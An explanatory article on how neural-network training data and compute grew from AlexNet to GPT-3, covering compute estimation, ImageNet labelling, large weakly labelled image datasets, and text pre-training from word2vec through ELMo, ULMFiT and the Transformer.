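# From AlexNet to GPT-3: the growth of training data and compute, and the three-stage training of AI assistants

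## How a network is trained, and how its data and compute are counted

A neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters automatically. A computer runs the network on many examples and adjusts the parameters a little at a time to improve the output. The training data is the collection of examples, and the training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Together they describe the scale of training.

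Training data and compute both rose steeply between 2012 and 2020. AlexNet, the image classifier that drew computer vision towards large neural networks in 2012, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI presented in 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens. A token is the unit of text that such a model reads and predicts, on average about three quarters of an English word. Over roughly the same decade, developers arrived at a three-stage method for building AI assistants such as ChatGPT. They first train a network to predict raw text (self-supervised pre-training), then train it on examples of the answers they want (supervised fine-tuning), and finally train it to increase a score derived from human judgements (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF).

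### Parameters, loss and gradient steps

Most parameters are weights. A layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers. Before training, the parameters have random values, so the output is noise.

Training a network requires a measure of its error, called the loss. For a language model, the loss is the average surprise at the token that actually comes next, where the surprise is −ln p if the model gave that token probability p. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8. If it instead gave the right token a probability of one quarter each time, its loss would be about 1.39, and with a probability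 of 1 the loss would be zero.

Training lowers the loss by repeating a short cycle. In the forward pass the network turns an input into a prediction, and the computer works out the loss. In the backward pass it calculates, for every parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient. A gradient step then moves all the parameters a short distance downhill:

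new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the step size, and for GPT-3 it peaked at 0.00006. Actual training runs use refinements of this formula that work on the same principle.

Each training step normally averages the gradient over a batch of examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives a full batch size of 3.2 million tokens. At that size, training on 300 billion tokens would take about 94,000 steps. The actual number was somewhat higher because the run began with much smaller batches. An epoch is one full pass through the training dataset. AlexNet was trained for 90 epochs, so each photograph was used 90 times.

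### Where the training signal comes from

In supervised learning, every training example includes the desired output, such as the label "leopard" for a photograph or the translation of a sentence. The loss measures how far the network's output is from that answer. People have to produce these answers, which takes time and limits the size of the dataset.

Self-supervised learning takes the answers from the data itself. For example, a network can learn to predict a hidden next word in a sentence, where the correct answer is the word that was hidden. Any text can be used this way, so the supply of examples is as large as the supply of text. The gradient step is calculated the same way as in supervised learning.

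In reinforcement learning, a model learns from numerical rewards, without a correct output to copy. It produces an output or takes an action, receives a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more probable. A program that learns chess this way may receive a single reward at the end of a game, with no indication of which moves led to the result. The reward can come from the rules of a game, an automatic check or, in RLHF, a second network trained on human comparisons.

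Fine-tuning means further training of a network that has already been trained. Brown and colleagues describe the usual method for language models, in which a developer updates a pre-trained model's weights on a supervised dataset for one task, typically with thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. This dataset can be tiny compared with the one used for pre-training because the model's parameters already encode a good deal about language.

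### Two estimates of AlexNet's compute

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. OpenAI's analysis *AI and Compute* used a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations, the number a machine completes in a day at 10^15 operations per second.

The more exact method counts operations. It starts from the number of multiply-adds in one forward pass, where a multiply-add is one multiplication followed by one addition. The count doubles, since each multiply-add is two FLOP. It then triples to take in the backward pass. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains the tripling. At each layer the backward pass has to work out the gradient for the layer's weights and also the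 gradient for its inputs, which the layer before it needs. Each of these calculations costs about as much as the forward pass, so a full cycle costs three forward passes. Multiplying by the number of examples and the number of epochs completes the sum. For AlexNet, OpenAI's figures are:

1.2 million images × 90 epochs × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP ≈ 0.0054 petaflop/s-days

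(The inputs in this rounded form multiply to 0.0056.)

When a paper leaves out the details of the network, an estimator can start from the hardware instead: number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation. AlexNet trained for between five and six days on two GTX 580s, graphics cards with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 operations per second. OpenAI assumed that the cards reached a third of that peak:

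2 chips × 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The utilisation figure is the weak point. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data from memory or from other chips, and because few workloads divide evenly over all their circuits. Epoch AI's guide collects values from 25 per cent for GPT-3 to 75 per cent for some small networks on a single chip, so a wrong guess can put an estimate out by a factor of two or three. OpenAI ran both methods wherever it could, and they agreed better than that range would suggest:

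| System | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | Chips × time × utilisation (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search (automated network design) | 22 | 31 |

The widest gap here is about 40 per cent. Some of OpenAI's other figures are much less certain. For Google's production translation system, OpenAI had hardware details only for a smaller experiment, so it multiplied its compute estimate for that experiment by the square root of 1,000, about 32, to allow for a larger dataset and fewer epochs. OpenAI claimed accuracy only to within a factor of two or three, which is good enough to track growth of many thousandfold but far too coarse to rank two models of similar size.

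### The 6ND rule for language models

For language models of GPT-3's type, operation counting shrinks to a formula that needs only two numbers. These models use the transformer architecture, in which nearly all the parameters are weights in matrix multiplications, and each weight takes part in one multiply-add for every token. With N parameters, the forward pass therefore costs about 2N operations per token. The backward pass costs twice as much, 4N. Over a training run of D tokens the total is

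C ≈ 6ND

For GPT-3, the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Brown and colleagues used a slightly more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters and got 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. That is about 670,000 times the compute used to train AlexNet. The ratio is approximate because the AlexNet figure is uncertain.

The rule leaves out the work a transformer does to compare each token with the others in its context, the stretch of text before it. This work grows with the length of the context and involves no parameters. Kaplan and colleagues show that, as a share of the 2N, it equals the context length divided by twelve times the width of the model. GPT-3 has a context of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, so the omission comes to about 1.4 per cent, but it would matter in a narrow model with a long context.

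The 6ND formula is inaccurate for networks that don't use each parameter once per input. An image network like AlexNet slides the same small filter across the whole picture, so one parameter takes part in many multiply-adds per image, and 6ND would give far too low a figure. It would give too high a figure for models that use only part of their parameters on each token. Brown and colleagues therefore used 3ND for T5, a Google language model with separate halves for processing input and producing output.

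Practice has changed little since. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's documentation for its database of AI models, describes both methods and recommends counting operations when enough details are available. For Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, Epoch AI obtained 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from chip-hours and 8.4 × 10^23 from 6ND. But many developers do not publish the inputs, and only 1,429 of the 3,731 models in the database have a compute figure. Epoch AI's error margins range from a factor of 3 for well-documented models to a factor of 31 for speculative ones. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about hardware and training time. For some models, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. It warns against using those estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because that would be circular.

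Two conventions affect any comparison over time. Epoch AI counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, so a 16-bit multiplication on a recent chip counts the same as a 32-bit one on an older card. The figures cover the training of the final model and exclude the failed runs and smaller experiments that came before it.

These estimates now have legal consequences in the European Union. According to the law firm WilmerHale's briefing *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP, and that it carries systemic risk if the total exceeds 10^25. GPT-3's total is about three times the lower threshold. Providers may estimate compute from hardware or from architecture, and must keep records of their method.

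### What counts as one training example

Training data, unlike compute, has no common unit, so its growth from AlexNet to GPT-3 can look enormous or negligible depending on what one counts.

| What is counted | AlexNet | GPT-3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images in the dataset; tokens processed | 1.2 million | 300 billion | 250,000 |
| Image presentations; sequences of 2,048 tokens | 108 million | about 146 million | about 1.4 |

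The ratio of 250,000 compares the number of answers available to learn from. Each photograph in AlexNet's dataset has one label, while every token in a text is an answer, because the model has to predict it. The ratio of 1.4 compares how many inputs each network processed during training. AlexNet's 1.2 million images were shown 90 times each, which makes 108 million presentations. GPT-3 processed text in blocks of 2,048 tokens, so its 300 billion training tokens made about 146 million blocks. Each block contains about 2,000 predictions, so counting it as equal to one photograph leaves out most of what the model trained on.

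The ratio of GPT-3's training compute to AlexNet's is the same whether a text example is a block or a single token. If each block counts as one example, GPT-3 processed only 1.4 times as many examples as AlexNet, but each required nearly 480,000 times as much arithmetic. Counting tokens instead gives far more examples, each requiring far less arithmetic, so the total does not change.

The larger ratio also has a flaw, because it compares distinct images with tokens that include repeats. Brown and colleagues sampled more often from the sources they considered better. They trained GPT-3 on 3.4 passes through Wikipedia but on less than half of the largest source, a filtered crawl of the web. Their figures imply that about 240 billion of the 300 billion tokens were distinct. Counting only distinct tokens, GPT-3's data was about 200,000 times as large as AlexNet's.

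Published figures for dataset growth generally count distinct items. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which draws on Epoch AI's database, counts each data point once, no matter how many times it is used in training. AlexNet is therefore listed with 1.2 million data points, and its 90 epochs affect only the compute figure. The D in 6ND instead counts every token processed, including repeats, so it exceeds the size of the dataset whenever a run lasts more than one epoch.

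The unit for counting training data varies with the field. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an older set of rules, prescribes images for image classification, words for language models and speech recognition, words in the input language for translation, and timesteps for reinforcement learning. Newer entries for language models count tokens instead, which makes a modest difference. The dataset that Kaplan and colleagues used held 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens. Counts can't be converted this way between fields, so Our World in Data limits direct comparison to systems in the same field.

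## 2012 to 2017: larger labelled datasets in vision, speech and translation

AlexNet learned from 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet, a database that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began building in 2007. From 2012 to 2017, the leading systems in image recognition, speech recognition and translation all depended on labelled data. The source of the labels largely determined how fast their datasets could grow.

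### Building ImageNet

In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) took their categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English nouns into about 80,000 concepts. They planned to collect 500 to 1,000 photographs for most of these concepts, or about 50 million in all. They searched for all of each concept's synonyms on several image search engines. They then added a word from the parent concept ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about one search result in ten showed the right concept, so they gathered more than 10,000 candidate images per concept and paid people to sort them.

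Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, did the sorting. They read a definition, looked at a set of candidate images and marked the ones that contained the object. Because workers make mistakes and disagree, several voted on each image, with more votes for harder concepts. If two workers voted yes and none voted no, there was 97 per cent confidence that a picture showed a cat, but only 83 per cent that it showed a Burmese cat. A separate group checked a sample of 80 categories and found that 99.7 per cent of the images were correct on average.

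The 2009 version of ImageNet held 3.2 million images. By the time labelling ended in April 2010, about 49,000 workers in 167 countries had checked more than 160 million candidate images, and the database had grown to 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories, short of the 50 million planned.

From 2010 the organisers ran a yearly contest on 1,000 of the categories, with about 1.2 million training images. PASCAL VOC, the older contest on which it was modelled, had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the scoring. Each photograph has a single label, even if it shows both a strawberry and an apple, so a program may name five objects per image. The top-5 error is the share of test images for which none of the five guesses matches the label.

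### AlexNet and the 2012 contest

Before 2012, few people in computer vision thought a program should learn its features from raw pixels. Researchers designed the features by hand, as formulas that summarise the edges and textures in each patch of an image, and trained a fairly simple classifier on the summaries. The winners of the first two ImageNet contests worked this way. Neural networks had recognised handwritten digits since 1989, but a large network with few training images tends to overfit, meaning it memorises its examples and does badly on new ones. In 2011 Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, a long-time advocate of neural networks, asked colleagues what would convince them. Jitendra Malik, a sceptic, suggested the PASCAL VOC benchmark. Hinton objected that its dataset was too small, and Malik proposed ImageNet instead.

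*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) presented the network now known as AlexNet. It has 60 million parameters in eight layers. The first five layers are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the picture, so a filter that responds to an edge can detect it anywhere. Three fully connected layers then combine the results into a probability for each of 1,000 categories.

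Many earlier networks used S-shaped functions such as the hyperbolic tangent between layers. The slope of these functions is close to zero for large inputs, so the gradient almost vanishes and training slows down. AlexNet used rectified linear units, which compute max(0, x) and have a slope of 1 for every positive input.

The network had 50 parameters for every training image, so overfitting was the main danger. Krizhevsky and his co-authors used data augmentation and dropout to limit it. For augmentation, they cut 224 × 224 pixel patches from random positions in each 256 × 256 image, mirrored half of them and shifted the colours slightly. Cropping and mirroring alone gave about 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 variants of each image. Dropout set a random half of the outputs in two of the fully connected layers to zero at each training step, so that no unit could depend on particular others. At test time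 all units were active, with their outputs halved.

The two graphics cards were consumer models that cost about $500 each. Neither had enough memory for the whole network, so each held half of it.

In the 2012 contest, a single network of this design had a top-5 error of 18.2 per cent, and averaging the predictions of five networks reduced it to 16.4 per cent. Adding two more networks, first trained on all of ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the contest's images, reduced it to 15.3 per cent. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team using hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2 per cent. On the 2010 test set, the final paper reports a top-1 error of 37.5 per cent and a top-5 error of 17.0 per cent. An abstract on the conference website gives 39.7 and 18.9 per cent for the same test, so both pairs of figures are in circulation.

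Every team could use the same images, so the size of the dataset cannot by itself explain AlexNet's lead, but it did make it possible to train a network of 60 million parameters. The rest of the field quickly switched to deep convolutional networks. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries used them in 2013, and almost all did in 2014. The table combines their figures with later ones from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

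| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC (hand-designed features) | 28.2 |
| 2011 | XRCE (hand-designed features) | 25.8 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25 |

A trained person has an error rate of about 5 per cent on this task. The training set stayed about the same size, so the fall in error from 16.4 to 2.25 per cent came from better network designs, more layers and more compute.

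### Reusing ImageNet features

Most vision tasks had far fewer labelled images than ImageNet, too few to train a network of AlexNet's size. Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, tested whether a network trained on ImageNet could help with these tasks. They trained their own copy of AlexNet, froze its weights and fed it images from other datasets. They then trained a simple linear classifier on the outputs of a late hidden layer. On Caltech-101, a set of 101 object categories, this gave 86.9 per cent accuracy with only 30 training images per category. The best earlier method, which combined five kinds of hand-designed features, reached 84.3 per cent, and a small convolutional network trained without ImageNet reached 65.5. Donahue and colleagues called the training on ImageNet "supervised pre-training" and released the weights so that others would not have to repeat it.

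*CNN Features off-the-shelf* (Razavian et al., 2014) applied the same idea to a wider range of tasks, using OverFeat, a different network trained on ImageNet. A linear classifier on OverFeat's features beat highly tuned specialised systems at tasks including recognising scenes, bird species and human attributes.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, examined which layers of a network transfer to a new task. They divided ImageNet's 1,000 categories into two halves, trained a network on one half, and copied its first few layers into a network for the other half. The first layer learns edge detectors and colour blobs that suit almost any image task, and later layers become more specialised. The researchers expected this specialisation to limit transfer, but they also found that neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training,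 so splitting the network between them makes the remaining layers hard to train. Transfer worked less well the more the two tasks differed, but even features from a distant task could be better than random ones. When the researchers kept training the copied layers on the second task, the new network often did better than one trained only on that task.

This is pre-training followed by fine-tuning, with human labels in both stages. It became the standard method for object detection, segmentation (assigning every pixel to an object or the background) and estimating body poses. Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* that researchers would consider it "foolhardy" not to use this method. Pre-training on text later replaced the human labels in the first stage with targets from the text itself.

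### Speech and translation

In speech recognition, a training example is a recording with its transcript. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei and colleagues, 2015) trained a network at the Chinese company Baidu on 11,940 hours of English speech. About 8,600 hours came from Baidu's own collections, because the public datasets were much smaller. The researchers also trained the network on fractions of the data and found that ten times as many hours cut the word error rate by about 40 per cent. If that rate holds at every dataset size, the error is proportional to (hours)^−0.22, and each further cut of 40 per cent needs another tenfold increase in data.

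Labels for translation were cheaper because parliaments, international organisations and companies already translate documents for their own purposes. Each sentence paired with its translation is a training example. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used 12 million English–French sentence pairs. One network compressed each English sentence into a list of numbers, and a second generated the French translation from that list one word at a time. Five such models together scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. A conventional system built on tables of phrases scored 33.3.

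Two years later, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, trained on 36 million public English–French pairs. They also used Google's internal datasets, which were 100 to 1,000 times as large as the public ones. Human raters found that the neural system trained on this internal data made about 60 per cent fewer errors than the phrase-based system it replaced. Between 2014 and 2016, then, public translation data grew threefold, and Google's internal data probably grew far more.

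### Why labelled image datasets stopped growing

Vision had no equivalent to the archives of translated documents. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) pointed out that processors had become more powerful and networks larger every year since AlexNet, while the standard training set still held about a million images. They attributed this to the lack of larger datasets with labels checked by people.

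Li's team found that a person could judge whether images belonged to a given category at a rate of at most two images a second. At that speed, an early plan for 400 million images, each checked three times, would have taken one person 19 years without a break. Russakovsky and colleagues describe a harder task, object detection, in which labellers had to find every object of 200 types and draw a box around each one. Asking about every type in each of the roughly 120,000 images that they labelled this fully would have taken 24 million questions. They avoided many of these by asking general questions first, since an image without any animal needs no question about dogs. Even so, the largest detection datasets in 2017 held only hundreds of thousands of images.

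### 300 million images with automatic labels

Sun and colleagues avoided this cost with JFT-300M, an internal Google dataset of 300 million images in 18,291 categories. An algorithm assigned the labels from web text, links between pages and user feedback. It started from more than a billion image–label pairs and kept the 375 million it rated most reliable. About 20 per cent of these labels were still wrong. Some pictures of tortoiseshell glasses had the label "tortoise". The categories also varied greatly in size, with more than two million images of flowers and 131 of train conductors.

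The researchers trained a 101-layer network on these images for two months on 50 graphics processors, then fine-tuned it for several tasks. The table compares its results with those of the same network trained on ImageNet. Scores run from 0 to 100. COCO and PASCAL VOC are standard datasets of images with labelled objects.

| Task | ImageNet only | JFT-300M first |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification (accuracy of the first guess) | 77.5 | 79.2 |
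| Object detection, COCO | 34.3 | 36.7 |
| Object detection, PASCAL VOC | 76.3 | 81.4 |
| Segmentation, PASCAL VOC | 73.6 | 75.3 |
| Pose estimation, COCO | 62.4 | 64.8 |

These are modest gains for 250 times as many images. To see how they depended on the amount of data, Sun and colleagues repeated the training on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. The scores rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the dataset size N:

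score ≈ a + b × log₁₀ N

Under this formula, every tenfold increase in data adds the same b points. For COCO detection, the score rose from about 31.9 with 30 million images to 36.8 with 300 million, so b was about 5. The number of categories made little difference. With 30 million images, the score was 31.2 using labels from about 1,000 categories and 31.9 using all 18,291.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of data, however, because each subset got four epochs, so the network trained on 300 million images also took ten times as many steps as the one trained on 30 million. Another result in the paper suggests that the extra steps mattered. Training on ImageNet's 1.2 million images for about 150 epochs gave a COCO score of 34.5, compared with 31.9 from four epochs on 30 million web images. The two runs processed broadly similar numbers of images, about 180 million and 120 million,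 so cleaner labels and many repeats raised the score more than having 25 times as many distinct images did. Sun and colleagues thought their results understated the value of data, since they had taken most training settings from work with a million images and had stopped well short of the ten epochs they planned.

### 3.5 billion images with hashtags

Mahajan and colleagues, at Facebook, went further and used the hashtags on 3.5 billion public Instagram images as labels. They picked up to 17,000 hashtags that matched WordNet nouns and merged synonyms such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos, but nobody checked the images. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) describes several weaknesses of hashtags as labels. Some, like #repost, have nothing to do with the picture, and users leave out most of what a picture shows. Even so, when Mahajan's team replaced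 a quarter of the hashtags with random ones, the networks' accuracy on ImageNet fell by only about two percentage points.

The best network reached 85.4 per cent on ImageNet, compared with about 79.6 per cent for networks of this family trained on ImageNet alone. It was pre-trained on 940 million of the 3.5 billion images, using 1,500 hashtags chosen to match ImageNet's categories. Part of the gain therefore came from pre-training on labels close to those of the test. On a broader test with 9,000 categories, pre-training with 17,000 hashtags gave a score about seven points higher than pre-training with 1,500.

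Accuracy again rose by a roughly constant amount each time the dataset grew by a given factor, and larger networks gained more from the extra data. Between one billion and 3.5 billion images, the gains were smaller than this trend, even on tests with plenty of room for improvement. Mahajan and colleagues concluded that their networks were too small for so much data. They also found that pre-training on hashtags gave worse results than ImageNet for locating points on the human body. A billion Instagram images gave a score of 65.3, against 67.0 for ImageNet, probably because hashtags indicate what is in a picture but not where it is.

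*Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) describes Google's successor to JFT-300M, which was ten times larger, with nearly 3 billion images. With automatic labels, human labelling no longer limited the amount of pre-training data, but developers still needed human labels to fine-tune a network for a particular task and to test it.

### When training from scratch does as well

In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) questioned whether pre-training on ImageNet was necessary. They trained object detectors on COCO's 118,000 images from random weights and matched the accuracy of detectors that started from ImageNet weights. Earlier attempts had generally done worse, which they attributed to two avoidable causes. Detectors train on very few images at a time, which disrupts a common method of keeping the numbers inside a network in a stable range, so He and his colleagues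 used methods that work with small batches. They also trained for much longer, because a network with random weights must first learn the edges and textures that a pre-trained one already has. Their results suggest that ImageNet pre-training mainly saves time on the new task.

Sun and colleagues had seen a similar result a year earlier. On JFT-300M, a network that began with ImageNet weights was ahead for the first 15 million training steps, but then one that began with random weights caught up.

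The result depends on having enough labelled data for the task. He and colleagues could still match pre-training with 10,000 COCO images. With 1,000, the detector trained from scratch scored 3.5 and the pre-trained one 9.9. Training from scratch also scored lower on PASCAL VOC, 77.6 against 82.7, although that dataset has about 15,000 training images. He and colleagues suspected that this was because its images contain too few labelled objects and categories.

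Their experiments also compared training from scratch with pre-training on about a million images. Mahajan and colleagues pre-trained on hundreds of times as many. Larger networks trained from scratch on ImageNet's own 1.28 million images stayed at about 79.6 per cent accuracy, so the gain from pre-training on ImageNet accuracy did not come from saving training time.

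## 2013 to 2019: pre-training on unlabelled text, then fine-tuning

People had to check ImageNet's labels, and the automatic labels of larger image collections were often wrong. Self-supervised learning on text needs no labels, because the network learns to predict words in the text itself. Between 2013 and 2019 researchers trained networks this way on billions of words, then adapted them to tasks with far smaller labelled datasets. At first they reused only a table of word vectors, but by 2018 they were reusing almost the whole network.

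### The next-token objective

The most common way to make targets from text is to predict each token from the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens u₁, …, uₙ, the loss is the average surprise:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁)

Here k is the length of the context in tokens. Take the sentence "The ship left the harbour", with each word as one token, and suppose that a half-trained model gives these probabilities:

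| Text so far | Correct next token | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | ship | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| The ship | left | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The ship left | the | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| The ship left the | harbour | 0.20 | 1.61 |

The average surprise is 2.53. A gradient step changes the parameters to make the four correct tokens more probable. One short sentence has produced four training targets without labelling. To lower the loss over many texts, a model has to learn grammar (a noun usually follows "the") and some facts about the world (ships leave harbours).

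### Word vectors

A network can only calculate with numbers, so a language network first turns each word into a list of numbers, called a word vector. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) presented word2vec, as it is now known, a Google method for learning these vectors from unlabelled text. One version predicts a missing word from the average of the vectors of the four words before it and the four words after it. Another, called skip-gram, predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle. In both, words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

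In earlier neural language models, most of the computation took place in a hidden layer between the word vectors and the prediction. Mikolov and colleagues removed this layer and could then train on 1.6 billion words in less than a day. A recurrent language model they used for comparison had taken about eight weeks on a single processor to train on 320 million words.

The vectors encoded relations between words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a point whose nearest word is "queen". Mikolov and colleagues wrote 19,544 questions to test such relations, for example which word relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big". On a subset of them, vectors of 600 numbers gave 24.0 per cent correct answers after training on 24 million words and 50.4 per cent after 783 million. For vectors of only 50 numbers, the same increase in text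 raised accuracy from 13.4 to 23.2 per cent. More text improved the larger model much more, a relationship that scaling laws later described for whole language models.

Developers used the vectors as the first layer of a network and trained the layers above it from random values for each task. Each word has only one vector, so "play" has the same vector in a baseball report and a theatre review.

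### Pre-training a whole recurrent network

A recurrent network can distinguish the two meanings from context. It processes a text one word at a time and keeps a state, a list of numbers that it updates with each new word. Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, pre-trained such a network on unlabelled text and then fine-tuned all of it, including the weights that update the state. They used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent design that holds information over longer stretches of text. They tried pre-training it on next-word prediction and as a sequence autoencoder, which compresses a document into one list of numbers and then reproduces the document from it.

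Their main test was IMDB, a set of film reviews that a program has to classify as positive or negative. It has 25,000 labelled reviews for training and 50,000 unlabelled ones. An LSTM that started from random weights trained unstably and had an error rate of 13.5 per cent. Pre-training by next-word prediction reduced the error rate to 7.64 per cent, and the autoencoder reduced it to 7.24 per cent, below the previous best of 7.42.

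Dai and Le also tested whether the gain from pre-training came from the word vectors or the rest of the network. On short reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes, pre-training on 7.9 million unlabelled Amazon film reviews cut the error from 20.3 to 16.7 per cent. When they transferred only the word vectors learned from the Amazon reviews, the error was 23.3 per cent, so the gain came from the rest of the network. An earlier system had reached 14.6 per cent using labels for another 215,154 phrases, so unlabelled text made up for much, but not all, of this extra labelling.

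In both tests the unlabelled text closely resembled the labelled text. Most tasks have no collection of millions of similar documents, which limited the method's use.

### ELMo and ULMFiT

Two papers from early 2018 pre-trained recurrent networks on general text instead. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) trained one language model to predict the next word and another to predict the previous word. They trained both for ten epochs on the 1B Word Benchmark, a collection of about 30 million sentences, and called the result ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models).

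To use ELMo on a task, the researchers ran each sentence through the two language models and recorded the numbers that every layer produced for each word. They then fed a weighted average of the layers into an existing network for that task as an extra input. In most cases they first trained the language models briefly on the task's text, without its labels, and then froze them. Only the weights in the average and the task's network learned from labelled examples.

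ELMo's vector for a word depends on the whole sentence. When "play" appeared in a sentence about baseball, the closest matches came from other sentences about sport, and when it appeared in a sentence about Broadway, they came from sentences about theatre. Peters and colleagues added ELMo to existing systems for six tasks and improved on the best published result in all six. One was SQuAD, a set of 100,000 questions whose answers are passages in Wikipedia paragraphs. Answers are scored from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct passage, and ELMo raised one system's score from 81.1 to 85.8. ELMo also reduced the need for labelled data: on a task that asks who did what to whom in a sentence, a system with ELMo trained on 1 per cent of the labelled data did about as well as the same system without ELMo trained on 10 per cent.

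Each of the six tasks still had a network of its own design. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, used a single network for all their tasks. Their method, ULMFiT, trains it in three phases:

1. The network, a three-layer LSTM, learns to predict the next word on 28,595 Wikipedia articles, 103 million words in total.
2. It continues next-word prediction on the text of the target task, ignoring the labels.
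3. Howard and Ruder add two new layers that output a category, and train the network on the labelled examples.

Howard and Ruder blamed earlier fine-tuning failures on how researchers had trained the models. If all the weights change quickly on a small labelled dataset, the network loses what it learned in pre-training, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. They therefore gave each layer a learning rate 2.6 times lower than the layer above it. In the third phase, they trained only the last layer at first and added one more layer after each epoch. They also raised the learning rate quickly at the start of training and then lowered it slowly.

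With 100 labelled IMDB reviews, ULMFiT matched a network trained from scratch on ten times as many. When its second phase also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many labelled reviews. In sorting news articles by topic, the equivalent factors were 20 and 50.

With all the IMDB labels, ULMFiT had an error of 4.6 per cent, compared with 5.9 for the best earlier system and 7.64 for Dai and Le's language model. ULMFiT's result comes from averaging the predictions of two networks, one trained forwards and one backwards. *Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation* (2019) reports somewhat worse results from rerunning the published code.

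Pre-training helped less when labels were plentiful. It reduced the error from 10.67 to 5.69 per cent on a dataset of about 5,500 labelled questions, but only from 5.52 to 5.38 per cent on 120,000 labelled news articles. He, Girshick and Dollár found a similar pattern for ImageNet pre-training later that year.

### The Transformer

Recurrent networks are slow to train on long texts. The network's state at each word depends on its state at the previous word, so a computer needs 500 consecutive steps to process a 500-word text. Extra processors can handle other texts at the same time, but they cannot reduce the number of consecutive steps each text requires.

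In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues removed the recurrent state. Their network, the Transformer, relates tokens to each other through an operation called attention. For each token, the network calculates how relevant every token in the context is, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to average information from all the tokens. In "The ship left the harbour", the new vector for "left" can draw on "ship" and "harbour" directly, without the information having to pass through the words in between.

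Within a Transformer layer, the calculation for one token does not have to wait for the result for another. A computer can therefore process all positions together in a few large matrix multiplications, which suit graphics processors well. GPT-1, a Transformer with 12 layers and a context of 512 tokens, needs 12 consecutive stages to process a text that would take a recurrent layer 512 steps. During training, the full text is already available, so the network can make all its next-token predictions in one pass, with a mask hiding the later tokens from each prediction. When the model generates text, it must produce the tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it. Attention works on pairs of tokens, so its computation grows with the square of the context length. A context of 512 tokens has 262,144 pairs.

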